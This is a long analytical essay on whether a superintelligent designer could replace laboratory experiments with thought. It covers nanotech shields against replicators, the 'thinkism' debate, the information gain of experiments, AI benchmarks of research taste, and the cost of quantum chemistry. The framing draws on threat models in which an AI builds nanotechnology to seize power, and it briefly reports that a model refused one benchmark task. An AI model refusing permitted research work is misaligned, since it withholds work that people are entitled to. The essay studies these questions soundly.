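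The same questions apply to a shield, although it is not a change to a human body. Its designers could use materials that no cell can make, and they would want to save individuals as well as species, so they might do better than evolution on both counts. The chemistry is also a disadvantage, because if no living thing can make diamond machinery, no immune system has ever met a replicator built of it, and billions of years of infections provide no data on what would stop one. The warning also applies in full to the biosphere in which the shield would operate, which is an evolved system that people understand poorly.

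### The 1997 debate

Bostrom and Sandberg discussed artificial immune systems in August 1997, eleven years before their chapter appeared, on the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied the feasibility of active shields. Sandberg answered that immune systems do fairly well against natural replicators, though they use a noticeable amount of energy, and that shields were therefore feasible but unlikely to be perfect. In the thread that followed, *Goo prophylaxis*, Bostrom (1997) agreed that biology gives some hope. But he asked what would happen if somebody designed the parasites, and whether complex organisms could survive among replicators that used new chemical reactions. He thought a designed defence might make up for a designed attack, but he had no answer to the question about new chemical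 reactions.

Yudkowsky (1997) drew the opposite lesson from the same biology, arguing that human immune systems are vastly more sophisticated than any virus, yet people still catch colds. He thought the only reason viruses had not wiped us out was that killing the host is a poor strategy for a virus, and that a designed replicator need not avoid killing its host. Sandberg objected that viruses do not move unopposed through the body, which contains about a kilogram of immune cells.

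He then sketched a design in which an inert skin, perhaps of diamond, would surround a body, a factory or a city, with similar walls dividing the inside into compartments. Small devices would check the surface markings of each part against a secret list of permitted types, while others watched for unusual activity. The system would destroy or expel any infected compartment. The devices could not copy themselves, and assemblers deep inside would make new ones. Yudkowsky was willing to grant perfect detection, but argued that if replicators had already covered the surroundings, they could lose one exchange after another and the defended area would still shrink.

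Sandberg replied that defenders who understood an attacker could mass-produce "antibodies", simple devices that stick to the attacker and clog it. They could make these faster than the attacker multiplied, since an antibody does not have to reproduce, break in or protect itself. Yudkowsky asked why the attackers could not use antibodies too, though he allowed that it might be easier to keep a mass of machines inert than to keep it active.

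Dan Clemmensen (1997) thought the problem was the delay in producing a defence. He wrote that the immune system works because it can very quickly learn to build a new defence from standard parts, and that it fails when it cannot learn fast enough. He assumed that people would design both the first dangerous replicators and the response to them at human speed, so the defenders would die before they finished. A superintelligent designer would shorten at least the part of that delay spent thinking.

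In their argument, Sandberg complained that Yudkowsky kept saying destruction is easier than creation without comparing any quantities. Yudkowsky asked how he could compare quantities for systems that did not exist. Both could invent designs and counter-designs quickly, and did so for days, but they got stuck because the answer depended on binding strengths, energy use and copying speeds that neither could look up.

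### Designing the defence after the attack begins

Robert Freitas, who works on the medical uses of nanotechnology, later proposed a defence much like Sandberg's antibodies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2006), who argued with Freitas about the proposal, writes that defenders would detect the hostile machines, quickly settle on a design for an antidote, and have factories produce it in large numbers. Nothing in the defence would copy itself. Kurzweil thought this would work in the early stages, but he expected a fixed defence to fail as the attacking machines became more intelligent. He noted that the evolved immune system does rely on cells that multiply.

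Kurzweil's main reason was that an attack could be stealthy. Replicators might first spread thinly through the whole biosphere, using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, and start multiplying everywhere at a later signal. Kurzweil estimated that defenders would then have about 90 minutes, and concluded that this would be too late to start designing an immune system. Growth by a factor of a thousand trillion takes about fifty doublings, so he was assuming one every 108 seconds. At Drexler's rate of one every thousand seconds, the defenders would have nearly fourteen hours, which is still much less than the week a human body needs to make its first antibodies.

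Freitas's plan looks better if someone notices the replicators while they are still spreading. Defenders could then keep captured specimens in a sealed laboratory and try antidotes on them. Offutt thought this experiment impossible, but defenders could do at least the part that needs no human subjects. At the replicators' scale, a test may take seconds, so much of the remaining work is design, which fast thinking speeds up. AI systems already design some medical antibodies. Success then depends on detecting the replicators in time and on whether factories can spread the antidote faster than the replicators multiply.

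Kurzweil pointed out a drawback of his own alternative, a self-copying defence that is already in place. From outside, it looks just like the first stage of a stealthy attack. It could also turn on the people it was meant to protect, as an immune system does in autoimmune disease. He didn't think this was a reason to go without one, since people would not live long without an immune system either.

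Under either plan, a detector needs extensive information about everything harmless to recognize an attacker it has never encountered. The evolution of immune systems doesn't show how long designers would take to gather that information, but the experiment needed to gather it is not forbidden. Engineers could release detectors that only report what they would have attacked, and count the false alarms over several years, without building any dangerous replicators.

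## How much a designer can learn from each experiment

A designer can get much more information from each experiment than the very little that natural selection got from each infection. People disagree about how much more, and therefore about how many experiments a superintelligent designer would need.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, thinks a superintelligent designer would need a great many experiments. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, he attacked the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called thinkism. He was responding to a scenario in which an AI system works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to a few laboratories and has nanotechnology days later. Kelly expected little to happen on the day after such a system appeared. In his view, no intelligence could learn how cells age by reading all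 the existing papers, or get from past fission experiments to a working fusion reactor in a day. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would discover nothing new about particles without a collider. He allowed that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but thought that the speed of living cells would often limit how fast it could go. Kelly (2017) restated the argument and added that experiments produce contradictory data, which then require more experiments.

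Four months before Kelly's first essay, Yudkowsky had taken nearly the opposite view in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the people of Earth are slightly cleverer than we are, and they see stars flicker about once a second. After six weeks they have received about four million bits, which they gradually recognise as a picture of objects in another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years, and from the first few the scientists infer much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

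### Answers that people already had

Kelly is right that thinking cannot reveal a fact that the data do not bear on. But he could not know that the existing papers on ageing lack the answer, because nobody has read them all.

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, combined published findings to propose a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers lose their blood supply in the cold. Some medical papers reported that people with the syndrome tend to have unusually thick blood, and others reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. Swanson could find no paper that connected the two, so he suggested fish oil as a treatment. He needed no new experiment to get the idea, but testing it took a small clinical trial, which supported him three years later.

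Michael Anissimov's reply to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013), gives older examples. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows nobody flew one until 1783. Craftsmen made lenses for centuries before anyone combined them into a microscope. In cases like these the bottleneck was thinking, and the eventual test could be very short. When the Montgolfier brothers sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel, the flight lasted about eight minutes.

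Anissimov claims that, in general, a more intelligent agent needs less information to reach the same conclusion. He cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. But they had seen Napoleon many times before. Someone who knows four thousand famous faces needs only about twelve bits to pick out one of them, so 168 bits are more than enough. The study shows how little information people need to choose among possibilities they already know, but they would need a better picture to learn what a stranger looks like.

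He also suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. That may be true in some fields, but his historical examples do not establish it, because in most of them people had missed an idea rather than run too many experiments.

### What a falling apple leaves open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the webcam claim. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on each apple several billion times harder. On video they fall side by side at the same rate and do not approach each other. This looks like evidence against masses attracting each other to a viewer who has never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction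 in a laboratory.

The first few frames show that the apple accelerates steadily, but the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. titotal had also tricked readers by inviting them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, both of which were computer graphics. The software that produced them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

Titotal refuted a stronger claim than Yudkowsky had made. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. One of titotal's rival explanations supports this claim. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, and Einstein started from that thought on his way to general relativity. A powerful reasoner might therefore consider the theory early. But it still could not tell from the video whether the camera was on a planet or in a spaceship,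 which an engineer would need to know to land something.

New data matter a lot in Yudkowsky's story too. After ten years with the first picture, the scientists are still divided between a theory of objects in five dimensions and a theory that the picture encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, are decisive evidence against the automaton theory. After the third picture, the scientists have to make a major revision to the winning theory. The humans build machines in the aliens' world after reading the aliens' physics papers and with the help of the aliens' laboratories. The humans get far more out of each observation than real scientists do, but they can't answer some of their questions until they get another one.

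### Expected information gain

Statisticians can put a number on how much an experiment is likely to teach. Suppose a designer has a list of hypotheses and gives each a probability p. The designer's uncertainty, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If there are N of them and they are equally likely, this is simply log₂ N, the number of times one has to halve N to get down to one. The expected information gain of an experiment is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

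expected gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result).

On average, a yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information. A single result can yield more, but only if it was improbable. Yudkowsky gives the same limit in his story, writing that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability.

If exactly one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one, the uncertainty about which it is equals log₂ 1,024, or ten bits. An engineer who tests a single part has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the fault and removing all the uncertainty. Otherwise 1,023 candidates remain, and the uncertainty is still 9.9986 bits. The expected gain from the test is about 0.011 bits. Finding the fault by testing parts one at a time takes about 512 tests on average.

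A better engineer connects 512 of the parts in a circuit that fails if any of them is faulty. Whether or not the circuit works, 512 candidates remain, so the uncertainty falls to nine bits and the engineer has gained one bit. The engineer keeps testing half of the remaining candidates and finds the faulty part in ten tests. Good reasoning has cut the number of tests about fiftyfold without any new equipment.

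The one-bit limit applies only to tests with two possible results. A camera or a gene sequencer can deliver billions of bits in an afternoon, so the quantity of data rarely limits designers. They usually lack measurements for which their hypotheses predict different results.

### Ten tests in one round

The engineer has to run the ten tests one after another, because each result determines which parts to connect in the next test. If each test takes a day, the search takes ten days, but a different plan can shorten it.

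The engineer numbers the parts from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as a sum of some of the values 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each value has one test, which pools all the parts whose numbers use that value. The engineer runs all ten tests on the same day. If part 600 is faulty, the pools for 512, 64, 16 and 8 fail and the others pass, and those four values add up to 600.

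The engineer still runs ten tests, but now in a single round, so R in the formula for the length of a project falls from ten to one. Running the tests together takes more material. Each pool contains 512 parts, so the ten pools use 5,120 samples, compared with 1,023 when the tests run one after another, and the engineer needs several samples of the same part at once. *If Anyone Builds It* recommends a similar exchange to fast thinkers, who can run many complicated tests together and accept results that are hard to untangle, because untangling them takes a fast thinker little time.

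Pooling works here because the engineer can list every possible answer before starting. Researchers often can't do this. Chemists cannot screen drugs against a receptor until somebody has discovered it, so if the discovery takes a round of experiments, the screening has to wait for a later round. The number of rounds a project needs depends on how often a result raises a question that nobody could have asked before.

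Designers can also skip a test if they can build something that works whatever the result. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions navigation satellites that could keep time either with Einstein's correction or without it, so nobody had to settle the question before launch. This works well when there are two possibilities and a switch is easy to add, but a shield that had to work under every theory of how replicators behave in soil would need many switches.

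A designer can also use expected information gain to judge whether a permitted experiment can replace a forbidden one. It can do so only if the rival hypotheses predict different results for the permitted experiment. For example, a tissue sample in a sealed dish could show whether a replicator breaks down nerves, but perhaps not whether a living body would clear the replicator before it reached the nerves.

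### Where better reasoning stops helping

Real tests are noisier than the circuit tester. If each pooled test gives a wrong answer one time in ten, it yields at most about 0.53 bits, and the engineer will need at least nineteen tests instead of ten to be nearly certain of the faulty part. The error in an average shrinks as the square root of the number of measurements, so halving the error takes four times the data. If the lifetimes of individual bearings vary by 10 per cent, testing a hundred bearings gives the average lifetime to within about 1 per cent, and testing four hundred gives it to within half a per cent. A better instrument can reduce the variation, but cleverer analysis cannot remove the rest. Engineers can run most of the repeats side by side, so noise increases the number of tests more than the number of rounds.

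Analysis also fails if nobody measured the thing that matters. titotal's example is a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies the point to sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets from a given amount of data. AI companies hope that better algorithms will let their systems learn new kinds of work from far less data. Reed replies that for most kinds of work the companies have descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, and that improving sample efficiency a thousandfold does not help if the relevant data amount to nothing. "Nothing" is probably too strong, since someone who has read about sailing will learn faster in a boat than someone who has not, but they still need to practice in the boat.

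Even plentiful data sometimes can't show which of two explanations is right. Several large studies in the 1980s and 1990s found that women who took hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks. The hormones might have protected the heart, or the women who took them might have been healthier and richer to begin with. More data of the same kind would have fitted both explanations equally well. In 2002 researchers reported on a trial that randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to take hormones or a placebo. They found no protection and, if anything, a slightly higher risk. Statisticians can sometimes rule out a causal explanation from observational data if the right things were measured, and a few had doubted the earlier studies. But doctors had to run an experiment and wait about five years to settle the question.

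Even a reasoner who knows all the laws cannot predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten doublings, or about twenty days. The true gain would be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. But many designs do not depend on a forecast. A builder who wants a roof to survive the winter needs to know how strong the storms can get, and can design it without knowing when they will come.

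The calculation of expected gain also assumes that one of the listed hypotheses is true, so it leaves out surprises that none of them allows for. Suppose the machine has two faulty parts, numbers 1 and 2. The pools for 1 and 2 both fail, so the engineer adds the two numbers and replaces part 3, which was fine. The slower search would have ended at a part that really was faulty, and when the machine still failed, the engineer would have suspected a second fault. Ten extra pools, each made up of the parts that one of the original pools left out, would have revealed the problem in the same single round, because a pool and its opposite cannot both fail if there is only one fault. But only an engineer who had thought of two faults would have included them.

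The makers of the Comet, the first jet airliner, had a surprise of this sort. They repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin, and it survived the equivalent of more than 16,000 flights. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. Before the repeated test, the engineers had put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength, and this had toughened the metal where cracks begin. A better reasoner might have noticed this effect. Any reasoner can set aside some probability for "something else", but it is hard to design a test for a possibility that nobody has described. The usual remedy is to watch the design in use for a long time, which brings back the waiting that Offutt described.

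### How well AI systems choose experiments

Until recently the debate had to rely on stories and history, because nobody had compared AI systems with experts at choosing experiments and then run the experiments each side chose. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research. To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, it has the system under test only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Human experts worked through the same second system.

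Each attempt was allowed 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor, within 120 hours of ordinary time. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In the published task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from a pool of about five billion, taken from web pages in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection does well in all nine.

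The 24 experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They got paid time to read up on the field, but could not use AI to design experiments. At least two of them attempted each task, and models were compared with the best attempt. If that attempt needed twenty hours of computing to reach a given score and a model needed ten, the model counted as twice as efficient.

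Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The figure is based on seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. The ratio for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. Among the leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much of the budget a model used, has doubled only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration.

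Jaffe and Sherburn also tested directly whether thought can replace experiments, by making an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It began to write down numerical predictions and to decide in advance when it would abandon a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its total cost by 53 per cent. The interval on that factor includes no improvement, but efficiency also rose across the lower settings as the model thought more. Extra thought therefore seems to save experiments in this kind of work, though the saving is modest for the amount of thought added.

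The models were weak at handling noise in experimental results. The strongest human experts first measured how much the results of identical runs differed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. The models also relied on known ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions, though they found none in the experts' submissions either.

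A factor of 2.3 is far below the hundredfold saving that Anissimov imagined. At one doubling every three months, a model would reach a hundredfold saving in about a year and a half, but only if that large a saving is possible. Nobody has worked out the minimum number of experiments needed, and the experts' best attempts may already be within a factor of ten of it.

The result carries over only partly to work outside computing. Scoring a submission typically took less than ten minutes, and the score measured exactly what the researcher was trying to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. A computer can also record every variable and repeat a run almost exactly, and none of the experiments was forbidden. *TasteVal* therefore tests how well a system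 handles noise and a limited budget. It barely tests for the problem in the hormone studies, and no task includes a flaw that takes ten years to appear. If the factor did apply to the ten-year project in the earlier example, two years of testing would shrink to about ten months.

In other tests of research judgment, people choose which experiment looks better. Anthropic built one from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77 per cent of the time. According to *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a post on a personal blog, the company also took real research sessions and compared a model's proposed next step with the one the human researcher took. Judges preferred Opus 4.7's step in 50 per cent of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence than *TasteVal*, because experts can favour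 a plan that would fail when tried.

In 2021, a group of chemists led by Abigail Doyle, then at Princeton, ran a contest closer to *TasteVal*. They first measured a reaction's yield for 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration. Fifty chemists and engineers then chose a few combinations at a time and saw the yields, and a statistical program did the same. The humans made better first choices on average, but the program overtook them within a few batches. It knew very little chemistry and was better at using the results so far to decide what to try next. The chemists who set up the contest had already used a good deal of chemical knowledge to decide which 1,728 combinations were worth considering.

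Biology has provided a test of how much an AI system can learn from existing papers. In February 2025 Google described a system it called a co-scientist. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA that are parasites of viruses spread among many species of bacteria. His group had spent years working out the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days the system gave as its first choice the hypothesis that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, which was what the group had found. An earlier paper from the group had given the system a strong hint. The system also offered four other hypotheses, and Penadés thought they all made sense. He knew which answer was right because his laboratory had done the experiments. The group then started new experiments on a suggestion it had never considered.

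## Replacing experiments with calculation

Penadés needed a laboratory to learn which of the co-scientist's hypotheses was right. A designer who could calculate the answer would not, and physics gives some reason to think such calculations are possible. Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already have the complete laws underlying everyday life, including chemistry and biology. They will surely find new particles, but past experiments imply that any undiscovered particle is too heavy, too rare or too weakly interacting to affect everyday life.

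If Carroll is right, the result of a chemistry experiment follows from known laws and the starting positions of the atoms. Mixing the chemicals is just an easier way to get a result that a big enough computer could have calculated.

Calculating how a real object behaves requires knowing where its atoms are, and someone has to find that out by observation. A physicist can calculate the properties of perfect silicon, but a real block contains impurities, and the laws of physics do not determine which ones. Similarly, no one could deduce from those laws which fungi live in a particular wood. Carroll acknowledges this limit and says it would be ludicrous to claim that physicists understand psychology or economics because they understand particles.

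The other difficulty is the size of the computer needed. Coveney and Highfield (2020), in *From digital hype to analogue reality*, quote the physicist Paul Dirac, who wrote in 1929 that the laws behind all of chemistry were known but led to equations "much too complicated to be soluble". They add that some ninety years later, chemists still could not convincingly predict the boiling point of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen atoms.

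### What an exact answer costs

Dirac's equations are versions of the Schrödinger equation, which governs how electrons are arranged in a molecule or crystal. That arrangement determines which bonds form, what colour a material has and whether it conducts electricity. Because every electron repels every other, the solution has to assign a number to each possible arrangement of all the electrons together.

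Suppose a chemist describes space very crudely, with ten points in each of the three directions. One electron then has 1,000 possible positions, two electrons have a million combinations of positions, and N electrons have

1,000^N = 10^(3N)

combinations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Just writing down the solution would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

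Chemists can avoid computing the full solution, just as one can find a good tour without measuring every tour. The most popular shortcut is density functional theory, or DFT, which Walter Kohn and others developed in the 1960s. It replaces the full solution with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point. On the same crude grid, salt then needs only a thousand numbers. The density determines the energy exactly, but the formula has one unknown term, the exchange-correlation functional, which covers the subtler ways in which electrons avoid one another. Chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to it.

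These approximations can be badly wrong. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The simplest form of DFT often predicts a gap half the true size or less. A method called GW, which takes more computation, comes much closer. But in a comparison published in 2006, a careful version of GW was still off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide.

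The methods' computing times also grow at very different rates as the number of electrons increases. If simple DFT takes a minute for 100 electrons, it takes about 17 hours for 1,000 and two years for 10,000. GW might take 100 minutes for 100 electrons, two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. The table compares what each method gains from a computer a million times more powerful.

| Method | Growth of cost with N electrons | Gain from a million times more computing | Typical error |
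|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution on the crude grid | 1,000^N | Two more electrons | Only that of the grid |
| Coupled cluster, in its most used form | N⁷ | About 7 times as many electrons | About 1 kcal/mol for well-behaved small molecules |
| GW | N⁴ | About 32 times as many | Up to about a tenth of the band gap |
| Simple DFT | N³ | 100 times as many | Half the band gap or more |

So a million-fold speed-up helps much less with simulation than with thinking. Moving work from the laboratory to the computer shortens a project only if the computer has the capacity to run the calculation, and a designer made of software needs some of that capacity to think.

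Small errors in energy matter because the rate of a reaction depends on them exponentially. It is proportional to

e^(−E/RT),

where E is the energy barrier that the molecules have to get over, T is the temperature and R is a constant. At room temperature RT is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), the unit chemists use for such energies. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 2.8 changes it more than a hundredfold.

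Simulating motion adds further computing time. A simulation that calculates forces from quantum mechanics has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and many proteins take around a millisecond to fold. Simulating that folding takes about a trillion steps, which have to run in sequence because each depends on the one before. At one second of computing per step, the simulation would take about 32,000 years.

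### How far better approximations can go

The computational physicist titotal, who rebutted the webcam claim, argues in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) that advances in theory will not make experiments unnecessary, because the equations are too hard to solve exactly and the approximations don't scale well either.

Others in the discussion replied that a designer rarely needs the exact answer, as Hall had pointed out to Offutt, and can look for a material whose properties are easy to calculate. They also argued that a theorist who cared only about diamond could probably build an approximation for it that works better than the general-purpose ones. One reader said they would be "really surprised" if AI systems as able as a good doctoral student, given enough attempts, could not find a fast and accurate exchange-correlation functional.

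It took less than two years and did not require such an AI system. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Skala, a neural network functional that a team at Microsoft trained. Its average error on a standard set of problems in the chemistry of the lighter elements is 2.8 kcal/mol. This is lower than the error of the best functionals in a class that requires more computation, and Skala's computing time still grows only as N³. But the error is well above the 1 kcal/mol that chemists need to predict laboratory results reliably. It has fallen as the team added training data, and nobody knows how much further it will fall.

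Luise and colleagues trained the network on about 400,000 energy differences that they had calculated with slow, accurate methods, and it learned to reproduce them with less computation. This took no laboratory work, so it is a real example of using computing power to gain knowledge about matter. Experiments still played a part, because chemists learned to trust the slow methods by comparing their results with measurements. But they had to make that comparison only once, and can now use the methods for molecules that nobody has made.

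Even a rough calculation can save experiments by ruling out most of the bad candidates. Suppose one candidate material in a thousand has the property an engineer wants, and a simulation keeps that one and rejects 99 per cent of the others. The laboratory then has to make about eleven materials instead of a thousand. This saves a great deal of money, but it saves less time if the laboratory could have made all thousand in parallel, and the remaining eleven still need a real test.

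### Designs chosen because they are easy to predict

Drexler's answer to the trouble with approximations was to avoid designs that need good ones. In what he called exploratory engineering, the engineer works out from known physical law what could be built, before anyone can build it, and leaves wide safety margins. The engineer has to show only that some design would work, rather than produce a finished plan as in design-ahead, and so can pick whichever version is simplest to analyse.

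*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page by Yudkowsky and Soares on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives several examples of using calculation in place of experiments. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes computers made of sliding diamond rods. At the time, he could calculate the behavior of rods more easily than that of tiny electronic circuits, though he did not think rods were the best way to compute. Freitas later designed an artificial red blood cell around a diamond or sapphire pressure tank. By his calculation, the tank would survive 100,000 atmospheres, and he proposed to fill it to only 1,000, so he could overestimate its strength by up to a factor of 100 without the tank bursting. Even with that margin, the artificial cell would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

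A safety margin protects only against errors in quantities that the designers thought to calculate. Engineers designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, near Seattle, to withstand a steady wind of more than a hundred miles an hour. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about forty miles an hour set the deck twisting until it fell into the water. The engineers had not considered that wind could make the deck twist. Freitas's blood cell could fail for a similar reason. He assumed that the body would tolerate it because some medical devices already have diamond coatings, but the body may react differently to billions of hard particles in the blood.

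### Calculating how fast replicators could spread

Freitas also used known physics on a question that nobody may answer by experiment, namely how quickly replicators could consume the living world. In Freitas (2000), *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, "ecophagy" means eating the environment. He started with a single machine weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and took the carbon in all living things as enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. If the machines grow exponentially with a characteristic time of 100 seconds, they need

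100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or about two hours.

Other limits make this impossible in practice. Machines that drift on the wind at ten metres per second would need more than three weeks to get from one place to the far side of the Earth, although they would need less if they started from many places. The tightest limit is heat. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them as diamond would release about 100 megajoules for every kilogram, on Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to save energy. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that depends on the fourth power of its temperature. If E is the total heat released in the last doubling, T the highest average temperature that the Earth reaches (in kelvins) and t the time in seconds, then

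t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

The first term in the brackets is the power that the Earth radiates, and the second is the power it receives from the Sun. Freitas's simplified Earth has no greenhouse effect and a normal temperature of 281 kelvins. If it warms by 4 degrees, T is 285, and if E is 5 × 10²³ joules, the last doubling takes about 20 months. Faster replicators would make the planet hotter and so be detected sooner. He concluded that careful monitoring would detect every kind of replicator he had considered in time for a defence.

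Freitas gives 20 months as the time for the whole process, but that seems to cover only the last doubling. By his own rule, the earlier doublings that heat slows down would take about another 20 months, for a total of more than three years. Defenders would then have more time to respond, though a more efficient replicator would reduce it. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that figure the last doubling would take about fourteen hours for the same warming. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that came close. Defenders also couldn't use heat to detect Kurzweil's stealthy replicators while they were still spreading thinly, because there would be too few of them to warm anything.

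Yudkowsky and Soares found a subtler fault in another part of the paper, about machines that live on air and sunlight. Drexler had assumed that a single radiation hit would disable a nanomachine. This was a cautious assumption for him because he wanted to show that the machines would work even if the problem was harder than it looked. Freitas adopted the assumption and gave his replicators heavy shielding, which slows their growth. That is incautious when estimating how fast they could spread, because it lowers the estimate. Errors in some of his other figures push it up, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

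The physics in the calculation is as well established as any, and no replicator design can violate the conservation of energy. The uncertainty is a factor of a thousand, and almost all of it comes from one number about machines that do not exist.

### What is possible and how soon

The economist Robin Hanson admires Drexler's *Nanosystems* and thinks that little in it is likely to be very wrong. But in *My Critique Of Drexler* (2013), he argues that exploratory engineering shows what physical law permits and tells us almost nothing about how soon people will be able to do it. Drexler's results would fit a future in which technology improves at its present rate for another few centuries before reaching the limits he described. Hanson guessed that engineers had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance to those limits since 1986, with no sign of speeding up, and had one to three centuries to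 go.

A reader answered that this might be right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could do it much faster. That depends on what kind of work remains. If it is mostly design, a fast designer might finish it quickly. The history of attempts to build with diamond gives some evidence about how much of it is design.

### Diamond machines on paper and in the laboratory

In the early 2000s Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration to build Drexler's kind of machinery. The Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk and would turn simple feedstocks such as natural gas into large diamond-like objects with every atom in its place. The founders hoped to have working factories on the market by 2030.

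The collaboration began with a single step, pressing two carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and leaving them there. titotal explains that a tool at this scale cannot simply let go of its cargo. The tool has to bond to the cargo, the cargo has to bond to the surface, and then the first bond has to break while the second one holds. One of the collaboration's papers used DFT to examine a tool that gripped the carbon with two germanium atoms. Lowering the carbon onto the surface released energy, so that part would work. But pulling the tool away took less energy if the carbon came with it than if the carbon stayed behind. In a simulation of the moving atoms, the tool failed to leave the carbon four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported success every time. titotal found this hard to believe, and a reader suggested that the vibrations of the atoms might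 explain it. They disagreed about which simulation to trust, and a laboratory result would have settled the question.

The collaboration's one experimental group, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, got no such result and gave up on diamond after ten months. Moriarty told titotal that the surface is extremely hard to work with. Apparently only one group had ever imaged its individual atoms, and without an image nobody could tell whether the carbon had stayed in place. The Nottingham group turned to silicon and used a tool tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch. Years of calculation had gone into choosing the tool, but the calculations did not cover the obstacle that stopped the work.

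The head of a company trying to build such machines went further in an online discussion of these simulations, saying that the company avoids relying on them. It picks reactions that release a lot of energy, so that the atoms are likely to end up where they should, then checks the results, repeats what worked and changes what didn't. The entrepreneur argued that in this field it is cheaper to run a reaction in the laboratory than to compute its outcome. The entrepreneur added that a competitor had bet on machine learning and failed, and that even a superintelligence would need years of laboratory work, because there is no body of measurements showing which approximations hold for these reactions.

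This is first-hand evidence, though it comes from someone with a method to defend, and parts of it are overstated. The entrepreneur said that calculations whose computing time grows as N⁷ could handle nothing bigger than helium, but chemists routinely run them on molecules with a dozen atoms or more. Skala's training data have the accuracy of such calculations. But Skala would not settle the entrepreneur's main worry, the weak attraction between nearby surfaces, because Luise and colleagues used a standard correction for that force rather than trying to learn it.

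The entrepreneur argued that thought alone cannot replace evidence, just as ten thousand geniuses, however long they think, cannot work out how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The analogy is not quite fair to the other side, because no law determines how many fingers a person holds up at a given moment, while the behaviour of carbon on clean diamond follows from known equations. Predicting that behaviour takes more computing power rather than more information. Predictions about a real diamond surface require both, because it has defects and stray hydrogen atoms that somebody has to find.

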